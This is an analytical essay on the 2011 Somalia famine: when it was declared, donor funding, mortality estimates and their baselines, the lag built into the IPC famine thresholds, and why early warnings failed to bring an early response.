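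Of the two regions that the UN named on 20 July, Lower Shabelle had stronger evidence than Bakool. Two surveys in Lower Shabelle found death rates of about 4.3 and 6.1 per 10,000 a day, two to three times the threshold. In Bakool the rate was 2.2, only just above it, and in October the CDC identified limitations in the Bakool data. Nur and colleagues argue that these limitations made little difference, because the food analysis and the surveys from neighbouring areas supported the same conclusion, and a repeat survey in August found a rate of 2.11. Their argument is reasonable, but on deaths alone Bakool was a borderline case.

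The famine declaration came less than three weeks after teams began collecting data on death rates. On the day of the declaration, UNPOS (2011), the UN's political office for Somalia, put the number of people in crisis at 3.7 million, up from 2.4 million in January.

Two weeks later, FSNAU's *Famine declared in three new areas of Southern Somalia* (2011) forecast that famine would spread to every region of the south within four to six weeks and last until at least December. Famine reached Bay, but the UN did not declare it in Gedo, Juba or Hiran. Extra aid may have prevented famine there, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic. The famine ended because relief reached more people and above-average rains in late 2011 brought a normal harvest. When the UN declared it over on 3 February 2012, nearly a third of Somalis still could not meet their essential needs.

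### The money before and after 20 July

*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey 2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House, compares the warnings with the funding. Between August 2010 and the declaration, FEWS NET and FSNAU produced 78 bulletins, one every four or five days, and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors. These figures, from a presentation by Hillbruner and Moloney, measure the amount of reporting rather than its clarity, since a bulletin on grain prices counts as much as a warning of famine.

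Bailey then used OCHA's records to plot donations to the UN's joint appeal for Somalia. Donors had provided $309 million by 20 July 2011 and $625 million by 20 August. They gave $316 million in that month, after averaging about $44 million a month over the previous seven.

The appeal also stayed about the same size from January to June, despite a failed harvest, the March warning and the poor April rains. Agencies raised it only after famine was declared. The unchanged request would have been a weak excuse for donors not giving more, because by 30 June, according to Bowden, they had met only 40 percent of the existing appeal.

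These figures show that the published warnings did not lead to a large increase in funding for Somalia, and that a large increase followed within weeks of the declaration. They do not show how much of that increase the declaration caused, because other events around the same time could have brought in money without the word "famine". The UN published shocking new death rates at the same time as the declaration, and agencies increased their appeal. *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (Center for Global Development, 2011) describes how, early in August, the US government also began to reassure aid groups that they need not fear prosecution if some food fell into the hands of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the famine areas.

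One donor's records show how hard it is to separate the causes. According to DFAT's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011*, Australian aid staff in Nairobi and Canberra saw early in the year that Somalia was deteriorating. They obtained about A$4 million for it in March and June, out of an eventual A$61 million. On 20 July, the day of the famine declaration, Australia announced A$25 million for the region. Officials can hardly have arranged that in a day, so they must have been working on at least some of the money before the declaration. A$10 million of it was for Ethiopia, where nobody had declared a famine.

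Australia announced another A$42 million five days later, when its foreign minister travelled to Somalia. More than half of this, A$22 million, came from Australia's regular annual contribution to the World Food Programme, which the agency had assigned to the crisis. It would look the same as new money in a chart of donations.

The Somalia appeal also does not include everything donors did before July. By early August the United States had provided $459 million to the Horn of Africa in that financial year and delivered 360,000 tonnes of food, much of it stored in the region in advance. But this aid was for several countries, and US rules had sharply limited aid to Somalia since 2009.

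Bailey's totals also record what donors had provided rather than what Somalis had received. Australia usually paid within two weeks of a pledge, but the European Commission's humanitarian office took 92 days on average to pay out what it had allocated, and the pooled fund for Somalia took 107. At that pace, a grant approved on the day of the declaration would have reached an aid agency in late October or early November, and the agency would still have had to buy the food and get it past the front lines.

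## How many people died before the declaration

Nobody kept a count of the dead during the famine. The British government put the toll of the whole famine at 50,000 to 100,000, according to The Independent's *Somalia*. The UN issued no death toll during the emergency.

The first scientific estimate came out in May 2013 and was far higher. FSNAU and FEWS NET had commissioned it from Francesco Checchi, an epidemiologist in London, and Courtland Robinson of Johns Hopkins University. They estimated in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (2013) that the crisis killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012. It is harder to establish how many of them had died by 20 July 2011, because much of the estimate, especially for the early months, comes from a statistical model.

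### What counts as an excess death

Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected had the crisis not happened:

excess deaths = (total death rate − baseline death rate) × population × days

In the earlier example, a district of 100,000 people just at the famine threshold had 1,080 to 1,350 excess deaths over 90 days.

Checchi and Robinson did this calculation month by month for 42 groups in southern and central Somalia. The people in each group shared a region and lived in much the same way, such as the herders of Gedo or the displaced people in Mogadishu. Checchi and Robinson analysed the groups separately because the crisis was uneven. In the July 2011 surveys, farmers along the river in Lower Shabelle were dying about five times as fast as river farmers in Juba.

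None of the numbers in the formula was readily available. Somalia did not register births and deaths systematically, and its last census dated from 1975. For the population, Checchi and Robinson started from an estimate of 9.3 million for the whole country in June 2010, whose geographic distribution another research project had mapped using satellite images. They then adjusted the size of each group every month for births, deaths and movement.

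### Surveys, and a model for the months without them

Household surveys gave the death rate directly for some groups and months. But only 61 surveys fell within the period Checchi and Robinson analysed, and most combinations of group and month had no survey.

They filled the gaps with a regression model fitted to 205 surveys from all over Somalia, including the calmer north, going back to 2007. The model relates the death rate in each survey to conditions that somebody had recorded continuously, even in places and months without a survey. Those conditions were:

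- whether the people lived in the north or in the less stable south and centre
- how they made their living
- how much fighting there had been about three months earlier
- whether there were epidemics
- whether WFP was working in the area, as a stand-in for aid in general
- how much cereal a labourer could buy with a day's wage

Death rates climbed steeply about two months after a day's wage fell below the price of 20,000 kilocalories of cereal. They climbed further where the World Food Programme was also absent, and the combined effect was greater than the sum of the two separate effects.

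To test the model, Checchi and Robinson left out each survey in turn and predicted its death rate from the others. About 77 percent of the predictions were within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 a day of the survey's figure. An error of 0.5 hardly matters for a group dying at 4 per 10,000 a day, but it is larger than the whole increase for a group whose rate has just risen from 0.7 to 1.1. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over 42 groups, but an error common to all of them would not.

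Finally, the researchers ran the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the death rates at random from ranges of plausible values. The middle result is their estimate, and the range that holds 95 percent of the results is their margin of error.

### What would have happened anyway

The baseline is the most contestable part of the estimate, since nobody can observe Somalia in 2011 without the famine. Checchi and Robinson tried three ways of setting it, with these results for October 2010 to April 2012:

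| Source of the baseline death rate | Excess deaths (95 percent range) | Excess deaths begin | Share from months with surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 surveys from times when a day's wage bought at least as much cereal as in mid-2006 | 163,600 (143,100 to 185,600) | December 2010 | 52% |
| 12 surveys from areas in IPC Phase 1 or 2 | 195,500 (178,100 to 213,600) | December 2010 | 47% |
| The model's prediction with the buying power of wages held at its pre-crisis level and no epidemics | 257,900 (243,600 to 272,700) | October 2010 | 40% |

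The preferred baseline is the model's own, which is specific to each group and estimated by the same method as the total deaths it is subtracted from. It gives the headline figure of 258,000 excess deaths, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five.

This baseline assumes that Somalia would have had no epidemics without the food crisis, which Checchi and Robinson admit is strictly incorrect. Some people would have died of measles or cholera anyway, so the assumption raises the estimated toll. Estimates across all three baselines range from 143,000 to 273,000 deaths. Checchi and Robinson thought the true number very probably lay within that range, most likely near the top.

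On the preferred baseline, the crisis killed 4.6 percent of the population of southern and central Somalia and 10 percent of children under five. In Lower Shabelle, it killed nearly 18 percent of young children. LSHTM estimated that the 1992 famine killed about 220,000 people, which was fewer than in this crisis but a larger share of the population.

The choice of baseline, the death rate taken as normal for Somalia, matters most where death rates rose only moderately. In Gedo, Hiran and the two Juba regions, where the UN never declared famine, the preferred baseline gives 45,000 excess deaths. With the baseline from periods when food was affordable, the estimates for the same regions add up to only about 9,000.

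Some of the detailed figures cannot be right. In Bay, the estimate for children under five (20,900) is higher than the estimate for people of all ages (20,700), which can happen because Checchi and Robinson modelled the two death rates separately. Their overall totals don't add up either. They estimate 595,300 deaths from all causes and 290,700 that would have happened anyway, a difference of about 305,000 rather than 258,000. They warn, beside a chart of monthly deaths, that the baseline totals are slightly imprecise, but 47,000 is a large discrepancy. It is a reason to treat the 95 percent range as too narrow. They also expected the range to be too narrow because they lacked the household-level data for most of the surveys.

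The population figures are also uncertain. They are 20 to 25 percent higher than the UN's 2005 estimates, which aid agencies were still using. The older figures would give a toll of 206,000 to 215,000. That is probably too low, because the population had presumably grown since 2005, but nobody knew by how much.

### The toll by 20 July 2011

On Checchi and Robinson's preferred baseline, the crisis was killing more than 20,000 people a month from May 2011 until at least September. They published the monthly series as a chart without a table of values, so their text supports only a minimum estimate of deaths before the declaration on 20 July. The start of May to 20 July is about 2.65 months, which at 20,000 deaths a month gives about 53,000 deaths, or roughly 50,000. Checchi and Robinson did not calculate this figure.

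The real number was probably higher. FEWS NET's *258,000 died due to severe food insecurity* (2013) gives a peak of about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August. At that rate, about 80,000 people would have died between May and the declaration. The higher rate is consistent with Checchi and Robinson's estimate, in the same study, that the overall death rate peaked at around 2.5 per 10,000 people a day in June and July, against a baseline of 0.5 to 0.8. If the 258,000 deaths were 4.6 percent of the population, the population was about 5.6 million, and the peak death rate works out at roughly 30,000 excess deaths a month.

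A higher baseline would lower these numbers, but tens of thousands of people had died before the declaration on any of the three baselines. The lowest of the three totals is about 94,000 below the preferred one. Spread evenly over 19 months, the difference is about 5,000 deaths a month, which would reduce the minimum for May to 20 July from 53,000 to about 40,000.

This part of the estimate also has the best evidence behind it. Interviewers in July asked about the previous 90 days, so their surveys cover roughly mid-April to mid-July. The coverage still had gaps. For example, nobody surveyed the settled residents of Mogadishu until October, so their death rate in May and June comes from the model. Many of the July questionnaires were also so short that they left out the number of young children in each household. FSNAU later withdrew the child death rates it had published based on them, and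 Checchi and Robinson had to fill in the missing number from other surveys.

### The deaths before May

The 50,000 excludes deaths between October 2010 and April 2011, for which the evidence is much weaker. Only about 40 percent of the 258,000 deaths come from months with surveys, and most of the period before May 2011 had none. For months without surveys, the model estimated deaths mainly from wages, cereal prices, fighting, epidemics and aid.

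Three of the surveys that Checchi and Robinson reanalysed were done between November 2010 and May 2011 in Somalia outside the northern territories of Somaliland and Puntland. They found death rates of 0.71 per 10,000 people a day among herders, 0.23 among river farmers and 0.89 among displaced people. None is far above the baseline range of 0.5 to 0.8. Three surveys are too few to represent 42 groups, and the one among river farmers has an obvious fault, since its figures imply more deaths among children than among people of all ages. Still, the surveys don't confirm that deaths were already rising.

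The choice of baseline also matters more in these months. A difference of 5,000 deaths a month between baselines is modest in June 2011, but it could be as large as the whole rise in October or November 2010, when deaths had only just begun to increase. That is probably why excess deaths start two months later with baselines taken directly from surveys.

If 30,000 people a month died from May to August and at least 20,000 died in September, those five months account for at least 140,000 of the 258,000 deaths. That leaves at most about 118,000 for the other 14 months, seven before May and seven after September. Even if only a quarter of those 118,000 came before May, the toll by 20 July would be about 110,000. The quarter is a guess, because the published text does not show how the deaths divided between the two periods.

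Checchi and Robinson concluded that deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before agencies expanded their relief work. This is plausible, because the rains and the harvest had failed by then and WFP had already left most of the south. But nobody measured the rise at the time, so the conclusion is about what probably happened under those conditions.

### Why deaths fell

The deaths continued after the declaration. More than 20,000 people a month were still dying in September, so by the same arithmetic as before, at least 47,000 more died between 21 July and the end of that month. The death rate then fell quickly. Among displaced people in Mogadishu, surveys found 5.83 deaths per 10,000 people a day in August and 1.79 in October. By April 2012 the death rate across southern and central Somalia was back to about its baseline.

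Checchi and Robinson found it difficult to explain why deaths fell so quickly, but they offered three possible causes. Epidemics, which had mostly struck in the first nine months of 2011, died down. A bumper harvest made food much cheaper relative to wages. More relief also reached the places that agencies could enter, including Mogadishu, some of it from donors and organisations that had not traditionally worked there. Somalis abroad may also have sent more money home. All this happened at around the same time, and the data were not good enough to show how much each factor contributed.

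They did believe that aid had made a considerable difference, and compared the famine with 2008. Food prices soared that year too, but relief agencies were still working in nearly all of Somalia, and the surveys showed no increase in deaths. In 2011, with most agencies gone from the south, a similar squeeze on food was far deadlier.

The comparison is suggestive, but the model is a weak test of it. Checchi and Robinson recorded only whether WFP was present, counting it as present everywhere until the end of 2009 and as absent from the whole south except Mogadishu after that. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a lack of aid from the effects of anything else that got worse in the south after 2009. The model also doesn't capture the expansion of relief after July 2011, because WFP's status in the south did not change.

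### Could an earlier declaration have saved them?

In UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013), Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's top humanitarian official for Somalia, said that "we could have done more before famine was declared" and that the warnings since 2010 had not led to enough early action. He was talking about late aid rather than a late declaration, but when the study came out, The Independent reported his statement as a UN admission that its delay in declaring famine cost lives.

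The study supports him on the aid, insofar as people were dying in large numbers before much of it came. It cannot show what an earlier declaration would have achieved. Its baselines describe a Somalia without the food crisis, not one with the same failed harvest and war in which the UN declared a famine earlier, in May for example. To estimate deaths in that case, Checchi and Robinson would have needed data they did not have on how much more money donors would have given, how soon it would have turned into food and medicine, and how many people agencies could have reached.

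For the same reason, the 50,000 deaths between May and 20 July do not measure how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Some of those who died lived where no agency could have reached them, and others would have died before aid arrived. But an earlier declaration might also have saved some of the people who died in August and September.

Much of the aid came only after the international press published photographs of dying children around the time of the declaration. "By then you are too late," Marthe Everard, the World Health Organization's director for Somalia, said in an article carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

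FSNAU usually held its first round of surveys each year in June or July. Checchi and Robinson proposed moving it to between February and April and adding extra surveys whenever conditions seemed to be getting worse.

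## Why the famine criteria are met late

Regular, coordinated surveys of the kind Checchi and Robinson called for would probably have shown sooner that more people were dying. But an area is in Famine only once at least 2 people in every 10,000 are dying each day, so even with good data, experts can classify a current famine only after many people have died.

Some of the delay is part of the definition, because the famine threshold requires that people have already died. The rest comes from the way survey teams measure deaths and from the weeks that analysts and reviewers need before anyone publishes a result. Better surveys and faster reviews could shorten only the delay after the threshold is crossed.

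### A district where the death rate doubles every 60 days

In the same district of 100,000 people, the normal death rate is 0.7 per 10,000 a day. If the rate starts to double every 60 days, it reaches 2 after 91 days. Even an observer who learned of every death immediately could not classify a famine until that day, when the district would already have had about 490 excess deaths.

Survey teams learn of the deaths later. They ask about the past 90 days, so they measure an average that includes weeks when fewer people were dying. If the current death rate is M and it doubles every D days, the rate s days ago was M × 2^(−s/D). Averaging this over a recall period of R days gives S, the rate that the survey finds:

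S = M × (1 − 2^(−R/D)) / (ln 2 × R/D)

With R = 90 and D = 60, S is about 62 percent of M. When the survey finds a rate of exactly 2, the true rate is therefore about 3.2. The time since the true rate passed 2 is:

D × log₂(M/2) = 60 × log₂(1.61) ≈ 41 days

Analysts then have to check and agree on the results, and the Famine Review Committee has to examine them. Three weeks for each step would be fast. The table adds up the delays for this invented district.

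| What takes the time | Days | Excess deaths meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The death rate rises from 0.7 to 2 | 91 | 490 |
| The 90-day average catches up and reaches 2 | 41 | 770 |
| Analysts check the survey and the committee reviews it | 42 | 1,450 |

In this example, most of the deaths before publication happen after the district crosses the threshold. The proportion depends on how fast the crisis grows. If the death rate doubled every 120 days instead, there would be about 980 excess deaths before the threshold and 1,600 after it.

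The delay from the recall period depends little on how fast deaths are rising. It is 37 days if deaths double every 30 days and 43 days if they double every 120, so a reasonable rule of thumb is a little under half the recall period. Asking about only the past 30 days would cut the delay to about 15 days if deaths double every 60 days. But at the threshold rate, a survey covering 3,600 people would record about 22 deaths instead of 65, and the margin of error would be much wider. When deaths are falling, averaging over the recall period makes the current rate look too high.

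### Bay, July to September 2011

The death rate seems to have determined when the UN declared famine in Bay region. Bay was included only in the third declaration, on 5 September. Checchi and Robinson re-analysed the surveys and estimated the death rate among Bay's farming and herding population at 1.10 per 10,000 a day in July (95 percent range 0.81 to 1.50) and 2.17 in August (1.64 to 2.88).

The analysts were right not to classify a famine on the July figures, because even the top of the range for the overall death rate was well below the threshold of 2. Today's rule would not have changed that, since it lets analysts use the death rate of young children only when the overall result is too close to call. The overall result was that close in August, but the rate for children under five was 6.16, and its entire range was above the threshold of 4.

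Malnutrition is harder to date because the sources disagree. Nur and colleagues list acute malnutrition of 58.3 percent and a death rate of 2.15 for Bay under the heading "July 2011". FEWS NET and FSNAU give the same two figures for August in slides they presented in early September 2011, and the re-analysed death rates also support August. The July heading in the later article is almost certainly a mistake.

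The slides contain no July figure for Bay, but Nur and colleagues write that the July surveys found malnutrition above 30 percent everywhere in the south except among the river farmers of Middle Shabelle and Hiran. That would put Bay over the threshold. Their list of exceptions is incomplete, though, since the slides also show July rates below 30 percent among Hiran's herders and Lower Shabelle's river farmers. Bay probably met the malnutrition criterion in July and fell short only on the death rate.

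The two death rates also suggest how bad Bay had become by August. Both surveys asked about deaths over 90 days. If teams did them a month apart, the recall periods overlapped by about 60 days, and the whole difference between the rates comes from replacing an early month with a later one. The average rose by 1.07 deaths per 10,000 people a day, or about 96 per 10,000 over 90 days, so the latest month's death rate must have been at least 3.2 per 10,000 a day higher than that of the month it replaced. This figure is rough, with a sampling error of about 2 in either direction. Still, people in Bay had probably been dying at more than the famine rate for some weeks before the declaration.

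Paperwork caused little of that delay. FSNAU and its partners conducted 16 surveys in August. By the time of the presentation, they had results from eight, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had verified six. The UN held its press conference within days.

Some regions never reached the threshold. In August, all three groups surveyed in Juba had malnutrition rates above 30 percent, but their death rates ranged from 1.25 to 1.82. In Gedo, the August data on deaths were unusable, so the analysts had to use July's. Yet Checchi and Robinson estimate, using their preferred baseline, that the crisis killed 5.0 percent of Gedo's population and 4.5 percent of Middle Juba's, compared with 2.9 percent in Bakool, one of the first two regions where the UN declared famine.

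The estimates for Gedo and Juba depend heavily on the baseline, so the ranking may be wrong. Such a ranking is still possible, because the threshold is a daily death rate, regardless of how long that rate has lasted. A district where 1.9 people per 10,000 die every day for a year loses 6.9 percent of its people without meeting the criterion, while a district with a rate of 2.1 for three months meets it and loses 1.9 percent.

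### Why the threshold is high

A lower death-rate threshold would have been met sooner in Bay, but also in years when Somalia had no famine. Checchi and Robinson found that many surveys before 2011 had death rates above 1 per 10,000 a day, but hardly any had reached 2. Malnutrition alone would have been no better a guide, since Nur and colleagues describe it as already "Very Critical" in Gedo, Bay and Bakool in 2007. A threshold of 2 distinguished 2011 from the bad years before it, which a term for the worst crises needs to do.

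People with opposing interests also had to accept the IPC scale. According to CNBC Africa, Nicholas Haan had the idea for it while working on UN relief in Somalia, where there was too little food for everyone and no consistent way to find those most at risk. One man, angry about his clan's share, had fired at aid workers. Haan wanted foreign experts and Somali leaders to agree on the evidence. Fixed numbers make that easier because a minister or militia commander who disputes the result has to dispute a measurement, and 2 deaths per 10,000 means the same in every district.

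Strict criteria also give donors more reason to trust a famine classification. In a 2025 study of the IPC, described below, experts on humanitarian finance reported "deep suspicion among donors" that agencies inflate their figures to make up for missing funds. If analysts applied the word "famine" to crises that turned out much milder, donors would have reason to discount the word.

This protection from politics is only partial. A government that can't dispute a measurement can still prevent it by keeping survey teams out, and a rule that requires evidence of deaths gives it a reason to do so. The IPC can also classify Famine using two thresholds and expert judgement, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

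Defenders of the criteria can also reply that nobody is supposed to wait until they are met before acting. Phase 3 already calls for urgent action, and Phase 4 more so. In June 2011, before the UN had declared famine anywhere in Somalia, analysts counted 1.75 million people in the south who needed life-saving aid. Donors could know that people in Bay were hungry without knowing the death rate there.

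Analysts can also project a famine before the deaths occur. In September 2011 FEWS NET and FSNAU forecast that conditions in farming and herding areas of Gedo, Juba, Hiran and Middle Shabelle would probably deteriorate to famine by December. At the time, death rates in most of those areas were below the famine threshold of 2 per 10,000 people per day.

This reply has no logical fault, but it describes how the system should work. In 2011 the forecasts of famine were also late, and much of the money came only after the declaration.

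Part of the trouble is that the word "famine" covers a long process. Paul Howe of Tufts University has proposed separate terms for the risk of famine, the process that leads to it, the famine itself and its legacy, according to the Feinstein International Center's *New insights for understanding when famines begin and end*. Officials could then agree that a famine process was under way while still disagreeing about whether it had become a famine.

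### A threshold designed for rural Africa

The war in Gaza raised a different objection, that the same death rate can reflect a much larger rise in deaths in some places than in others. In a letter to The Lancet titled *Rethinking current famine classification*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue that the IPC's death thresholds were designed for rural African settings and don't suit urban, middle-income populations. Before October 2023, Gaza's death rate was below 0.1 per 10,000 people a day. Deaths from non-violent causes would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine threshold of 2, compared with the six- or sevenfold rise they estimate for rural Somalia or South Sudan.

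The contrast is even greater for southern Somalia than they suggest. FSNAU's median death rate there was 0.7 per 10,000 people per day, so a rise of less than threefold was enough to reach the famine threshold of 2.

They also use the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, one of Europe's best-known famines, to show how late deaths come. Rations in the occupied western Netherlands fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before deaths began to rise. By March 1945, infants in the major cities were dying at a rate of 3.4 per 10,000 a day, four times the pre-war rate, and children aged one to four at 0.5, seven times the earlier rate. If infants made up a fifth of the under-fives, the combined rate was about 1.1, roughly a quarter of the IPC's threshold for young children, so the Hunger Winter would not count as a famine by this measure.

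The sevenfold rise may not be due only to the famine. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47*, a population-based study, found that deaths among children over one were less directly connected to the famine than infant deaths, and more connected to the violence of war. The IPC would exclude deaths from violence. The rise among infants is firmer evidence, and the study recommends infant mortality as an indicator of famine severity in similar settings.

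Choosing a replacement for the threshold is also hard. If the IPC required a sevenfold rise in the death rate everywhere, Gaza would meet the criterion at 0.7 deaths per 10,000 a day, which is the normal rate in southern Somalia. Southern Somalia would need a rate of 4.9, which only one of the groups surveyed in July 2011 had reached, so the rule would have missed most of the Somali famine. Requiring a fixed number of deaths above normal would be fairer but would change little, because an excess of 1.3, the gap between southern Somalia's normal rate and the current threshold, would still mean a fourteenfold rise in Gaza.

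De Zwarte and colleagues want agencies to collect more sensitive indicators, such as birthweight, but do not propose a new number. Dutch babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy were about 300 grams lighter than those born before the famine. Birthweight could be useful in a city with working maternity wards, but much less so in rural Somalia, where nobody systematically registered births or weighed babies. It may also give only slightly earlier warning than the death rate, since a baby exposed for a full three months would have been born at about the time Dutch deaths began to rise.

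Their letter is less convincing where it claims that the system "cannot recognise mass starvation until it is well advanced". Their own evidence for mass hunger in Gaza is the IPC's finding that about 95 percent of the population was in Phase 3 or worse from December 2023 to October 2025. The famine classification, which attracts the most attention, came late, in August 2025, but the IPC had recognised extreme hunger long before then.

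### Do analysts undercount hunger before it becomes famine?

If urgent action should start at Phase 3, analysts need to identify Phase 3 in time. In 2021 the IPC asked a group of American researchers to evaluate its work, according to the University of Illinois. The resulting paper, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Food, examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023.

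They first tested whether analysts were avoiding the Phase 3 threshold, which is 20 percent of an area's people. Most working groups round their estimates to the nearest 5 percent. If the threshold had no influence, the number of areas at each percentage should follow a fairly smooth curve. Instead, 46 percent more areas than expected were at 15 percent, just below the threshold, and fewer than expected were at 25 and 30 percent. Working groups that wanted to attract money would have produced the opposite pattern.

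For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the household survey data that the IPC working groups had used. They averaged the available hunger indicators for each area and compared the result with the official estimate. By the indicators, 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, but the working groups had counted 226.9 million, missing more than one in five. Most of the shortfall was in areas well away from the 20 percent threshold, so reluctance to cross it explains only a small part.

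The benchmark is open to question because nobody can observe the true number of hungry people, and the IPC trains its analysts not to take a simple average. In Tete, Mozambique, analysts had good local reasons to set aside an alarming food score. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* also describes the correlations between the indicators as generally very low. Michelson and her colleagues left out each indicator in turn to check whether a single misleading one was responsible, and the pattern remained. That makes a systematic undercount likely, but the figure of one in five is much less certain.

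The most likely explanation is that analysts are cautious. Undercounting was greater where the indicators disagreed more, and the researchers suggest that analysts may choose lower figures because they fear being accused of exaggerating. Many of the 21 people the researchers interviewed suspected that the estimates were exaggerated, and none complained that they were too cautious.

The researchers found no undercounting in Phase 4 and above, and their sample included only one famine, so the study can't show that analysts are slow to recognise famine itself. It suggests that analysts label some areas "Crisis" too late or never, and that these areas therefore lose some of the time for early action that defenders of the famine criteria rely on.

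Even a perfect analysis covers only the places where somebody collects data. The World Bank reported in 2026 that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for a global report on food crises had no usable figures on acute hunger. About 44 million people lived in crisis-affected areas of those 18.

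## Why the warnings did not bring an early response

Analysts published a bulletin on Somalia every four or five days, so a lack of figures does not explain the late response. People who examined the failure afterwards blamed officials' incentives, Western policy towards al-Shabaab, the loss of access, long familiarity with bad news from Somalia, and the hope of rain. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, but comparing Somalia with Kenya and Ethiopia, which went through the same drought, offers a partial test.

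### Fear of blame, and nobody in charge

Bailey interviewed 30 staff of donors, aid agencies and early-warning services, and drew on a two-day workshop with experts. He describes incentives that lead donor officials to wait for certainty. One interviewee at an aid agency said of these officials, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." If an official releases $10 million in March for a famine that never comes, the money looks wasted and anybody can trace the decision to her. If the money does prevent a famine, she cannot prove that there would have been one. If she waits and a famine comes, officials in other capitals waited too, and none of them could have prevented it alone.

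Paying early can make sense even when a crisis is fairly unlikely. Bailey cites a study for the British aid department that estimated the cost of responding to a single drought. In the Wajir district of Kenya, early action would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, it would be cheaper on average whenever

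chance of a crisis > cost of early action / cost of emergency response

The break-even probability is 33 percent in Wajir and 13 percent in southern Ethiopia. The true figures are higher, because early action rarely removes the whole need for relief, and costs in a war zone like southern Somalia could be quite different. An official who read the March 2011 alert could not have compared the risk with this threshold, because FEWS NET gave no probability for its worst case. The calculation would not have changed her own position either, since she would be blamed for a false alarm while any savings from acting early would go to the budget.

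At the aid agencies, the people who read the warnings usually could not act on them. Staff in the country watched the forecasts, but headquarters decided whether to respond. A worried country officer might forward a bulletin to someone who got a hundred emails a day and feel that she had done her duty. At one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they misunderstood its funding rules and thought an emergency response would push them over budget. One interviewee complained that agencies kept so few records that nobody could establish whether a decision had been made or who had made it.

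The agencies also left their joint appeal unchanged because donors had funded only part of it. One interviewee argued that a new appeal when the old one "was only 35 per cent funded would have looked ridiculous". The timetable made the problem worse because, according to Save the Children and Oxfam's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), the UN assessed needs for the 2011 appeals in September 2010, before the October rains failed. In Somalia, agencies had also got into the habit of asking for what they thought they could deliver rather than what people needed.

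The interviews are good evidence of how officials saw their choices, but weaker evidence of what caused the delay. Bailey quotes people anonymously, does not say how many of the 30 held each view, and spoke to them after a disaster, when it is easier to blame the system than a colleague. Fear of blame also exists every year, so it can't explain why donors sometimes move quickly. They responded slowly and reluctantly to Ethiopia's food crisis of 2000, but much faster and on a larger scale to its crisis of 2003. Officials presumably feared blame just as much in 2003. Bailey attributes the change to Ethiopia having become an important partner in the American war on terror.

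### Counter-terrorism law and the politics of aid

In Somalia, the war on terror had the opposite effect. The United States had designated al-Shabaab a foreign terrorist organisation. Executive orders made financial transactions with the group a crime, and aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison under a separate law on material support if their supplies reached it. Britain, Canada and the European Union also had counter-terrorism laws.

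Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its aid. The EU also cut back, according to Seal and Bailey's *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (2013). The remaining money came with extra checks, which raised agencies' costs and slowed them down.

The timing of the change is the best evidence that policy was holding back aid. The US government partly relaxed its restrictions within weeks of the famine declaration. Al-Shabaab still held power in the famine areas in August 2011, so the government could presumably have done the same in April.

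It is hard to say how much of the delay donors' anti-terror strategies explain. Bailey calls the delay "an obvious and inevitable consequence" of these strategies, but funding may have fallen partly because the World Food Programme (WFP) had left the south by then, which gave donors fewer ways to spend money there. US pressure may have contributed to WFP's departure. Bailey also raises the possibility that donors deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, but says this is unproven.

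Publicity can change what a government wants. One of Bailey's interviewees remembered a minister's office calling after news coverage of an emergency to ask for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But reporters need something to show, and another interviewee struggled to persuade one to visit Niger before its 2010 food crisis because there were no dead cattle to film. Bailey also cites an analysis of US emergency aid from 1964 to 1995, which found that news coverage played only a marginal role and foreign policy mattered most. The photographs from Somalia may therefore have influenced the response less than people usually think, although the analysis ends 16 years before the famine.

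### Who could still work in the south

WFP withdrew from southern and central Somalia in January 2010, after repeated attacks on its staff and reports by UN monitors that significant amounts of food aid were going to al-Shabaab and other armed groups. Al-Shabaab then accused WFP of political motives and banned it. WFP's evaluation of its work in Somalia gives the same sequence of events. The agency with the main responsibility for food aid was therefore absent from the worst-affected areas throughout the famine.

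In November 2011 al-Shabaab banned 16 more UN agencies and charities. The ban made the later relief effort harder, but it came four months after the famine declaration, so it can't explain the earlier delay in aid.

Some organisations could still work in al-Shabaab's territory, with restrictions. Seal and Bailey name Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent, Islamic charities and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). However, a synthesis of evaluations by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), through which the main international aid agencies coordinate, lists the ICRC among the organisations that al-Shabaab banned. Both accounts can be right if al-Shabaab banned the ICRC late in the famine.

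The organisations that kept the most access worked largely outside the UN's coordination system. Seal and Bailey think the two were connected. The UN in Somalia had a political role as well as a humanitarian one, and it had links to the government and the African Union force, which were both fighting al-Shabaab. Agencies that coordinated through the UN and depended on Western funding could hardly appear neutral.

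Al-Shabaab made the hunger worse in other ways. Seal and Bailey cite reports that it restricted the movement of people trying to leave and taxed farmers' crops. Lack of access limited what anyone could have done, but it does not excuse the lack of preparation. In the fourteen months between WFP's withdrawal and the March 2011 alert, the agencies never produced a joint plan for feeding the south without WFP, although they had discussed the need for one several times.

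### An emergency every year

A humanitarian worker told Bailey, "The map of Somalia is painted red every year." Bailey thinks donors probably discounted the warnings for this reason. When malnutrition is always above the emergency level, a very bad year looks much like an ordinary one. Mark Bradbury described the same process in Africa in 1998 and called it the normalisation of crisis.

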